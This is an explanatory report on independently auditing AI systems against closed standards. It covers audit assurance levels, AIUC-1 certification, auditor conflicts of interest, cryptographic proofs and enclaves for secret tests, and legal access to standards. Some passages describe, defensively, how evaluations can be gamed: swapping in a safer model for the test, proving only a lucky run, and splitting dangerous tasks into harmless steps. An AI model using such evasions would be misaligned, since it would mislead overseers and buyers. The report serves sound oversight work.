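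They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

The levels rate the auditor's access to the developer but not to the standard. An auditor could have years of access to a company and still rely on a scheme owner to run a secret test and report the score. A buyer who reads "AAL-3" on a report about a closed standard should therefore also ask whether the auditor read the whole specification.

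### Correct findings that mislead

Even a truthful auditor can mislead readers by examining the wrong part of a company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one.

An auditor may examine only a company's well-protected public chatbot and miss research models that have far fewer safeguards. The auditor may also miss a change in settings, since a developer can make a product more dangerous without changing the model, by loosening a filter or connecting it to a new tool. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, for example when a model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that splits the task into harmless-looking steps. An auditor may also test the public product's defences but overlook the company's own servers. Anyone who steals a model from those servers can run it without the safeguards that the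 auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the company as a whole. No single team is likely to know enough to do this, because it requires expertise in AI evaluation, computer security and corporate governance, and perhaps also biological weapons. They suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists and take responsibility for their work.

Many of the people best qualified to audit AI companies have worked at them and still own shares in them. Including these people weakens the audit's independence, but excluding them all might leave too few competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

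The paper has more than 40 authors, and some of their employers would gain from a larger market for audits. Two authors are from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which owns AIUC-1, and one is from Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for private verification of AI. This is a reason to read the paper's case for private auditing with some care, though many of its proposals would place new restrictions on auditors.

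### Outside assessment as it was in 2025

Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist, though they counted the evaluator METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1. Their survey of practice up to December 2025 found that most outside evaluators had only the access that any customer has, while a few government institutes and other evaluators had more.

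Evaluators usually worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. The developer could influence the timing and scope of the work and what the evaluator published. Some developers mentioned outside evaluators in their model reports without naming them, so readers couldn't ask them what they had done. Most assessments also covered a single point in time and included little about how the company made decisions.

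The evaluators also depended on the companies' goodwill for access, and sometimes for money. An evaluator that hoped for access to the next model might word its report cautiously, even if it reported nothing false. None of the twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study promised to let outside evaluators publish freely.

### AIUC-1 step by step

Commercial certification is further along than auditing of whole AI companies. AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents, shows how the five conditions fare in a working scheme. The process runs as follows:

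1. AIUC writes the standard. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, which range from data privacy to harm to society. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, companies such as Microsoft, Cisco and the voice-AI developer ElevenLabs contributed technical advice.
2. AIUC accredits the auditors. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) received provisional accreditation in the summer. It became fully accredited in November, after AIUC had watched it audit Cresta, a customer-service platform.
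3. The developer chooses an accredited auditor and the agent that it wants to certify.
4. AIUC looks for gaps in the developer's policies and safeguards, then helps the developer to close them. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes this help as including new policies and technical work.
5. AIUC attacks the agent with adversarial scenarios and looks for faults such as invented facts, leaked data and unsafe use of tools.
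6. The outside auditor examines evidence such as computer code, settings and logs, and writes a report. AIUC issues the certificate.
7. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns once a year.

The process before certification typically takes four to eight weeks. Schellman (2026), an assessment firm, became the first authorised auditor in February.

The outside firms give AIUC-1 a check that a self-assessment lacks. But AIUC itself tests how the agent behaves, after helping the developer prepare. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, but this protects only the independence of Schellman's work, not AIUC's.

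AIUC's interest in insurance could make its certification either more lenient or stricter. A certificate makes a developer eligible for the insurance that AIUC sells, so AIUC earns more if more developers pass. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by Lenny Zeltser, reports the founders' reply that careless certificates would cost AIUC money when customers made claims.

The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) says "leading insurers" offer the policy. If those insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC has less to fear from a lenient test, though they could stop working with AIUC after a few expensive mistakes. An insurer also has little financial reason to worry about harm that never leads to a claim. For example, if a certified agent gives thousands of people slightly bad advice, few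 of them may find out.

### What a buyer learns from the certificate

A buyer can see AIUC-1's requirements, including seven on data and privacy, all of which are mandatory according to Resilient Cyber. The buyer may also be able to see what the developer received. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certified company receives a certificate, a badge for its website, and an audit report with the test results. A buyer who sees only the badge knows that at least one of the company's agents passed. The report is much more useful, so the buyer should ask for it.

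Announcements often emphasise the number of tests. AIUC says that certification put ElevenLabs through more than 5,000 simulations, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) says that its certified product underwent more than 900 technical tests. A buyer can't tell which certification was harder to pass without knowing how varied the scenarios were and how many the agents failed.

Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also recommends looking closely at the requirements on safety and society, some of which a developer can satisfy with documents alone.

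In October 2026, AIUC announced a joint certification with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, a widely used report on a supplier's general controls. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports the partners' claim that the certification is the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

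The accountants bring long experience with rules on independence. But pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2 doesn't by itself stop AIUC from testing agents it helped to prepare. Zeltser writes that SOC 2 auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of a "fast and easy" result have damaged SOC 2's credibility.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

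The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly put about half of them under the new arrangement and left the others under the old one. The new arrangement changed several things at once:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditor's measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
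- In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old arrangement, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from a plant's chimney, while the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. So 93% of plants had a clean report, but only 41% complied. Even if every compliant plant got a clean report, only about 44% of the clean reports were true. That is barely above the 41% of all plants that complied, so a clean report gave a plant's neighbours almost no information.

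The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. It also led the plants to pollute less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The researchers mainly tested the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show precisely how much each one contributed. A regulator that copied only the central payment shouldn't expect the full effect.

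The lesson is harder to apply to AI. A chimney reading is quick to repeat and the legal limit is public, but to back-check an audit against a closed standard, the second auditor needs the same confidential specification and the same access to the system as the first. That is expensive but possible, and the scheme owner doesn't have to publish anything. Owners of closed standards can therefore use the experiment's methods to make their audits more believable, by assigning the auditor, paying from a common fund and repeating some of the work.

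### Credit ratings and other people's money

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to say how safe they were. Scholl explains in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that when an agency hesitated to give the top rating, the bank could take its business to a more compliant competitor. Government recognition of the agencies didn't remove this pressure.

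The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. That was partly because the agencies relied on poor models and misjudged how far house prices could fall, so the figure doesn't measure dishonesty. But an agency that wanted to keep its customers had little reason to look for faults in a model that gave those customers the ratings they wanted.

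Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on its findings, but that this isn't enough if the auditor hopes for more work from the same client. They want auditors to avoid relying on any one client, to keep auditing separate from consulting, and to wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. They also want progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

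A limit on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client would be difficult to apply in frontier AI. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If every client paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and ten to avoid exceeding 10%. METR listed only twelve companies with published frontier safety frameworks. A firm that audited only these companies would need most of them as clients, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary. An auditor with other lines of business could meet the limit more easily.

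International rules already exist for auditors who assess organizations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. According to *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certifiers, including on their competence. These add to the requirements in ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certifiers of management systems in general.

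ISO/IEC 42006 also gives examples of what a certifier may do for clients without a conflict of interest. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, an Indian accreditation body, reproduces two of them. The certifier may teach public courses if it gives only generic, publicly available information. It may also visit a client before the audit, but only to settle the scope and find out whether the client is ready.

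AIUC's help with policies and technical fixes goes well beyond either example. AIUC isn't breaking ISO/IEC 42006, because that standard doesn't apply to AIUC-1. But buyers can't assume that every AI certifier follows the same rules on independence.

### Should private verifiers compete?

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, proposes that governments set safety goals and license independent verification organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers could volunteer for the scheme in exchange for some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to achieve the government's goals could lose its licence. Freedman hopes the scheme would separate technical facts from political choices.

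In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic made a related proposal that the government require companies to buy the services of a private regulator. Private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of reaching goals the government sets. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Brundage and colleagues agree that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, but also want public bodies to oversee the auditors.

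Scholl thinks that competition would ruin the scheme. A developer will choose a verifier that is fast, cheap and easy to satisfy. The verifier risks losing its licence only if the government notices its poor work, which may take years. The credit rating agencies profited from lenient ratings long before they faced any penalty, and the penalty never threatened their survival. Scholl also objects that Fathom's plan leaves out a power that Hadfield and Clark's would give the private regulator, which is to penalise a developer without dropping it as a customer.

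Customers can't be relied on to demand strict verifiers either. Someone who buys a building wants strong fire rules because she might be inside when it burns. The buyer of an AI system may bear only a small part of the harm it causes, so she might prefer a lenient verifier in order to get new features sooner.

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient verifier, but Scholl says it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to keep verifiers competing, but for the regulator's approval instead of the developer's. The regulator could assign the verifiers, repeat some of their work, and give more assignments or higher pay to those whose findings held up.

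This would work best for errors that a second team can find quickly, such as a wrong failure rate. It would do much less to show whether the test predicts a rare catastrophe, because both teams can apply the same bad test correctly. Freedman, Hadfield and Clark argue convincingly that private experts can develop tests faster than a legislature can, but Scholl has the better argument about letting developers choose who applies them.

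### Laws and pledges since 2025

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but not to undergo an independent audit. Two other Californian bills from 2025 went further, though neither became law that year. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. This was close to Fathom's plan. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

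A public list of auditors makes it easier to find out who did an audit, but lenient auditors can join the list as easily as strict ones. Anyone reading an audit measure, such as Illinois's SB 315, should check who chooses the auditor, who pays, and how much of the report the public can see.

In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, President Trump and leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but she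 is right that the accord lacks these definitions.

In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company can see far more than customers, which could help provide the access that Brundage and colleagues found missing. But they may also come to identify with the people they work beside. Whether the public benefits will depend on who appoints and pays the evaluators, and whether they can publish bad news without the company's permission. A proposed industry standards body might eventually set common rules on these points.

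### What a public audit report must contain

When a standard stays closed, the audit report has to provide some of the information that readers would have gotten from the published standard. Brundage and colleagues recommend that reports state their scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The public might see only a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. For a closed standard, readers also need to know which parts of the specification the auditor saw and what the auditor thought of the specification.

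The table sets out a minimum, with entries for an invented hospital chatbot.

| What the report should state | Example |
|---|---|
| The standard, its version, and what the public can't read | Version 2.1; prompts and their mix withheld to prevent gaming |
| How much of the specification the auditor read | All of it |
| The exact system, and anything left out | Model 4.3 with its drug database and safety filter; staff-only versions excluded |
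| The work done, the level of assurance, and any refused requests | Six weeks at AAL-1; company refused access to its incident log |
| The result, the uncertainty and the pass mark | 12 failures in 3,000 independent conversations, or 0.4%; upper limit about 0.65% at 95% confidence; pass mark 1% |
| Earlier attempts | Failed in March; developer then changed the filter |
| Who chose and paid the auditor, and other ties | Assigned by the regulator; paid from a common fund; no consulting work |
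| When the result stops being valid | After 12 months, or earlier if the model, database or filter changes |
| The auditor's opinion of the standard | Too few adversarial prompts for a product open to the public |

None of these entries reveals a test question or gives developers much to train on. The company's refusal to share its incident log may be embarrassing, and that is one reason to publish the refusal. If the report left it out, a reader would assume that the auditor had looked at the log and found nothing wrong.

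The owner is most likely to resist the last entry, because it means paying for criticism of its own standard. The contract, signed before the work begins, should therefore guarantee the auditor's right to publish that criticism. An auditor can say that a test has too few adversarial prompts without revealing any of them, and a hospital that reads this can run its own adversarial tests before it lets patients use the chatbot.

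## Cryptographic proof of conformity to an undisclosed standard

A reader of an audit report has to take the auditor's word for whatever the scheme owner keeps secret. Cryptography can replace some of that trust with a calculation anyone can check. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) showed how this could work for automated government decisions. Its first goal is to let people confirm, without seeing the rule, that an agency applied the same rule to everybody and fixed it before knowing whom it would affect.

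The main example in *Accountable Algorithms* is the lottery in which the US State Department awards 50,000 visas a year. Programming errors led to wrong results in the 2012 lottery, and some applicants suspect that the government picks favourites. Publishing the program wouldn't show whether they are right, because it draws random numbers that nobody can reproduce. Publishing the applications would expose the applicants. The paper proposes that the department publish a sealed digital copy of the program long before the draw, and later a sealed copy of the applications. The department would then publish a proof that this program, run on these applications, gives the announced winners.

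The same approach can work for a secret safety test. Suppose a scheme owner has 1,000 secret prompts for hospital chatbots and allows at most 10 harmful answers. A developer's chatbot gives 7. The developer wants to prove that the chatbot passed without publishing its weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model), and the owner doesn't want to publish the prompts.

### Sealing the test

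A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. People usually make one with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

The owner puts the prompts, the marking rule and the pass mark into a file *T*, adds a long random number *r*, and publishes

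*C* = hash(*T*, *r*).

The random number stops people from guessing the contents. If the owner sealed the pass mark alone, a developer could hash every number from 0 to 1,000 and see which fingerprint matched. To open the commitment, the owner releases *T* and *r*, and anyone can recompute *C*. The owner can't substitute an easier test, because its fingerprint would be different.

The developer commits to its weights in the same way, and should do so before it sees any prompts. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model that passes a test its developer knew beforehand may do worse on fresh data.

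### Proving the pass

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Ben holds the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks Ann whether he swapped them. He repeats this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, Ann would have to guess, and she would get all 20 answers right only about once in a million attempts. If she does get them all right, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

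To prove a computation, the developer first turns it into equations. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if answer *i* is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let *f* be the number of failures. The developer has to show that

- *s*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − 1) = 0 for every answer, so that each mark is either 0 or 1;
- *f* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀₀₀;
- 10 − *f* is one of the numbers 0, 1, …, 10.

Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving what a language model wrote, uses the prime 2,130,706,433. With that prime, 10 − 12 = 2,130,706,431, which isn't on the list, so a chatbot with 12 failures couldn't pass.

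The hard part is proving that the sealed model wrote the answers and that the sealed marking rule produced the marks. For one long text, Solberg's record of the model's calculation contains about 600 billion numbers. The developer commits to all of them, and the proof system in effect combines the equations those numbers must satisfy into a polynomial that equals zero everywhere only if every equation holds. It then checks the polynomial at a random point. A polynomial of degree one million that isn't zero everywhere has at most a million zeros, so with about 2^124 possible points, a false claim would pass less than once in 10^31 attempts. To keep the proof zero-knowledge, the developer mixes in random numbers that disguise the few values it has to reveal.

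The proof keeps the test secret from the public but not from the developer, who is the main reason for hiding it. The developer has to run the model on the test's prompts, so the owner must hand them over. Published systems have the same serious limitation. For example, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proving facts about a model's training, includes the evaluation texts in the public statement.

The owner could use each set of prompts only once, but good prompts are expensive. *pvCNN* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2022) adds homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The developer runs the private part of an image-recognition network on encrypted test images, and an outside server runs the rest. This protects the tester's images, but the paper's networks are far simpler than those behind chatbots.

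Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the developer could still repeat the test in secret and give a valid proof of its luckiest run. *Accountable Algorithms* proposes deriving all the random choices from a starting number that the developer can't control. The developer might commit to one number in advance and combine it with another that a trusted outside body publishes later.

### Running the test on trusted hardware

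A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate for it. When a program loads, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key derived from that secret. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the program they expected. This is called remote attestation.

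The comparison is useful only if outsiders can rebuild the program from its source code and get the same hash. Otherwise, they know that the enclave is running some fixed program but not which one, as *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains.

In the example, the owner and the developer first agree on a program that checks both fingerprints, runs the test, releases only the verdict and deletes everything else. Each party checks the attestation before sending its encrypted secret to the enclave. The chip then signs a statement that links the two fingerprints to the verdict "pass".

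| Step | The public learns | The developer learns | The scheme owner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner seals the test and announces the pass mark | A fingerprint, a date and the limit of 10 failures | The same as the public | Nothing new |
| Developer seals the model | A second fingerprint and date | Nothing new | The same as the public |
| Developer gives a zero-knowledge proof | The sealed model had at most 10 failures on the sealed test | All 1,000 prompts and the exact score | The same as the public |
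| Alternatively, both use trusted hardware | The same verdict, if people trust the hardware | The verdict, but no prompts | The verdict, but no weights |
| Owner opens the commitment after retiring the test | The prompts, and whether they match the original fingerprint | The same as the public | Nothing new |

### What proofs cost

The early systems handled only small models. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit. The developer first commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. A user can then send any audit question that a program can compute, and the developer returns the answer with a proof.

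Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested their method on small image classifiers and a film recommender. Checking whether the recommender was suppressing a particular film cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points, and $10.59 for one within 1 point. A copyright check on about 1,000 training images cost $108. The most expensive audit, which involved training the recommender twice to see how a change would affect it, cost $8,456. They compare this with $13 million, their figure for the average cost of a financial audit of a large American company. The comparison favors their method because a financial audit covers a whole corporation.

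Language models need much more computation. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters (weights) "computationally prohibitive". The following measurements show how quickly that has changed. The first is from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and the second is from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

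| Proof system | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, as measured in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, under 1 billion parameters | 526 seconds for 16 tokens, on 32 processor threads |
| zkLLM, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run of the model |
| Sable, from Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one graphics processor (GPU) |
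| Anthropic's FlashProve, as described by Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 on one GPU |

The hardware differs, so better methods account for only part of the improvement. Proving with Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but the cost is now low enough for a test. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving 1,000 test conversations of that length would cost about $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours. Proving the marking would cost extra.

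Sable isn't zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. Sable also proves the output of a whole-number version of the model, because the usual decimal arithmetic can give slightly different results on different hardware. This version picks the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Unless customers also get the whole-number version, the proof covers a slightly different chatbot from the one they use.

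FlashProve hides the weights. But according to Solberg, its default proof checks only one token after each stretch of text, while a safety test has to cover the whole answer. An optional setting checks every token, but less strictly. Each commitment to the weights can also be used for only a limited number of batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that avoids such a limit by adding fresh random numbers to each proof.

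These are research results rather than products that a scheme owner can buy. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output.

### What trusted hardware costs, and whom it requires people to trust

Trusted hardware avoids most of the computation needed to produce a cryptographic proof. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports three benchmarks run on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, inside an Amazon enclave without a GPU. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which matches its figures for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At the enclave's rates, a test with 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would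 take 30 hours and cost about $12.

Newer GPUs can run enclaves themselves. Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure that this adds less than 5% extra computation. They used an enclave to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. They believe this was the first test of one organisation's proprietary frontier-class model on another's closed benchmark in which neither organisation could see what the other had supplied.

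The trial also shows how far practice is from the ideal. Some of the code stayed hidden from the evaluators because Google would have had to rewrite much of its software to let outsiders check all of it. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce each build of the enclave's operating system. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud provider, unless that provider colludes with the chip maker. But here Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which ran the evaluation, knew about the hidden code and accepted the arrangement. AVERI probably still had better protection for its prompts than if it had sent them to Google in the usual way. But a sceptic would have to trust Google more than the paper's phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests.

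Even a perfect setup relies on the hardware being secure, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on different manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes it harder to pass off a false result, but it also makes secrets easier to steal, because a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the prompts or the weights.

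### A valid proof of the wrong thing

A valid proof that a chatbot passed a sealed test doesn't show that the test measures safety, since the standard's owner could have sealed 1,000 questions about the weather. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about software, which can match its specification perfectly even if the specification is unlawful or bad policy. Replying to them in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code.

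An owner can, however, prove some facts about a hidden rule. *Accountable Algorithms* gives the example of a lender proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. A scheme owner could similarly prove that at least 20% of its sealed prompts carry the label "adversarial", which would have helped the outsider in the earlier worked example judge the mix of prompts. A human auditor would still have to read the prompts to check that the labels were accurate, and could then sign the fingerprint of the version she had read.

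The owner might also seal a strict test and a lenient one, both with genuine commitments, and later open whichever suited it. A developer could do the same with twenty versions of its model. Kroll and colleagues recommend publishing commitments somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or the US government's official journal. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposes using a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite, to prevent back-dating. A date alone doesn't stop anyone from sealing several tests on the same day. The scheme's rules should therefore allow only one entry per version of the standard in a public register, and require every certificate to cite that entry.

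A party may also refuse to open a commitment, or claim to have lost the random number needed to open it. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then assume the worst about the contents. Better still, the party can give a zero-knowledge proof at the start that it knows the contents.

### Checking the model that customers get

A developer could pass the check with a safer model and then give customers a cheaper one. Luck and colleagues describe the usual remedy, in which the developer proves that each later answer came from the model it committed to. In *Attestable Audits*, the customer's chatbot runs in an enclave that links every reply to the audited model and its score. The commitment should also cover the safety filter, the instructions and any connected database.

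Proving every answer would be expensive. At Sable's price, proofs for a million requests of 4,096 tokens would cost $64,000. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, and sampling or trusted hardware for heavy traffic. Sampling can work well if the developer doesn't know in advance which answers it will have to prove. Suppose the developer uses the wrong model for 5% of 10,000 answers and, after receiving the answers, customers demand proof for a random 1% of them. The developer has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection, as long as customers treat a refusal to prove an answer as a failure.

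### Human judgement and paperwork

Some checks need a person or a physical object. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a company that wants to prove, without revealing the molecule, that its AI has designed a promising drug. A prospective partner needs a physical sample to test the drug independently, but could analyse the sample to discover the molecule's structure.

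Safety standards rely heavily on human judgement too. AVERI's staff evaluated the Gemini answers themselves, so the verdict depended on their judgement as well as on the enclave. Human raters could sign and seal their marks before learning whose chatbot they are rating. A proof could then show that the total is correct, but not that the raters had read the answers carefully.

Conformity with organisational controls is even harder to prove. A company can prove that it had a file with 200 signed training records on 3 March, but not that the staff paid attention during the training. An auditor can interview the staff and sign a separate finding for each control. The company could then prove, without publishing the findings, that an accredited auditor had approved all of the controls, but readers would still have to trust the auditor's judgement.

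## The right to read standards that have legal effect

The owners of most private schemes may seal a test, prove results against it and keep it secret. But when a law relies on a standard, people can claim a right to read it, and courts in the European Union and the United States have largely sided with them. This right covers few AI standards so far. The first standard written for the EU's AI Act came under it in October 2026.

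### How a private standard gains legal force

The most direct way to give a standard legal effect is incorporation by reference, in which a legislature names the standard in a law and requires people to follow it, without copying out the content. American building rules often do this in two steps. The International Code Council, a private body, writes the International Building Code, and the 2018 edition refers to standards from ASTM, a non-profit that develops technical standards for many industries. Several jurisdictions, including Philadelphia, then adopted the code as law, according to *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of a recent court case. Builders in Philadelphia therefore have to follow ASTM standards whose text is not in the city's laws.

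EESC (2026), a summary of a hearing at the European Economic and Social Committee, notes that standards are normally voluntary but can become mandatory when an EU law refers to them directly.

More often, the EU uses a presumption of conformity. The law sets broad requirements, such as that a toy must be safe, and a harmonised standard supplies the technical detail:

1. The European Commission requests a standard from one of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI.
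2. Experts draft the standard, and the body adopts it.
3. The Commission checks the text against its request and publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. It doesn't publish the text.
4. From then on, authorities presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The European Commission points out that a manufacturer may use another technical solution, but it must then show by other means that its product meets the law. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes this as the harder task and says that, in practice, manufacturers find it difficult or impossible to avoid the standard.

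The AI Act works in the same way. According to the European Commission's request for AI standards, a high-risk system that meets a cited harmonised standard counts as meeting whichever requirements in Articles 9 to 15 the standard covers. These articles deal with matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. Developers of certain high-risk systems who apply harmonised standards can also assess their own product before it goes on sale, instead of having a third party assess it. This makes it more important that outsiders can at least read the standard.

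### The argument for free access and the standards bodies' reply

People can't follow a rule they can't read, and they can't tell whether anyone else is breaking it. A parent who suspects that a toy is illegal may need to know which test it had to pass. Voters also can't judge officials who rely on a rule whose content they don't know. A modest fee is a much smaller obstacle than secrecy, and a toy manufacturer can easily pay it. But the fees add up for a journalist who wants to compare thirty standards, and nobody expects her to pay to read an ordinary statute.

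The standards bodies reply that sales of standards fund their work. CEN-CENELEC says that companies and other market players provide the expertise and fund the organisations, and that users support them by buying the standards. If the sales income disappeared, someone else would have to replace it. Large companies might offer to do so, but they would probably expect some influence in return.

*The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, published by KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety in standards, reports that CEN and CENELEC had 24,982 European standards in early 2026, of which 3,614 were harmonised. If every harmonised standard were free, about six-sevenths of the catalogue would remain on sale. But income from sales could fall by more than one-seventh, because companies have a particularly strong reason to buy the standards that help them comply with the law.

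DIN, the German standards institute, told KAN that it had not yet suffered financially. This is only weak evidence against the funding argument, because DIN attributes it partly to the limits that European institutes have placed on free access. At the time, DIN offered 446 harmonised standards for free, about an eighth of the total, and people could only read them online.

Some countries fund standards in other ways. Slovenia now uses taxes to help pay for harmonised standards so that the public can read them for free. The national standards bodies of Britain, France and Spain earn most of their income from certification, test marks and training. But certification income brings the same kind of conflict of interest as AIUC's, and DIN has stayed out of certification to protect its neutrality. For standards that the law relies on, public money looks like the best source of funding, because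 taxpayers already pay for drafting the law.

### From a cracked building to toy safety

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). A construction company had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked because the stone contained pyrite. The Irish Supreme Court asked the CJEU to interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The CJEU can interpret only EU law, so it had to decide whether the standard was part of EU law. It held that the standard was, because of its legal effects, even though a private body had written it.

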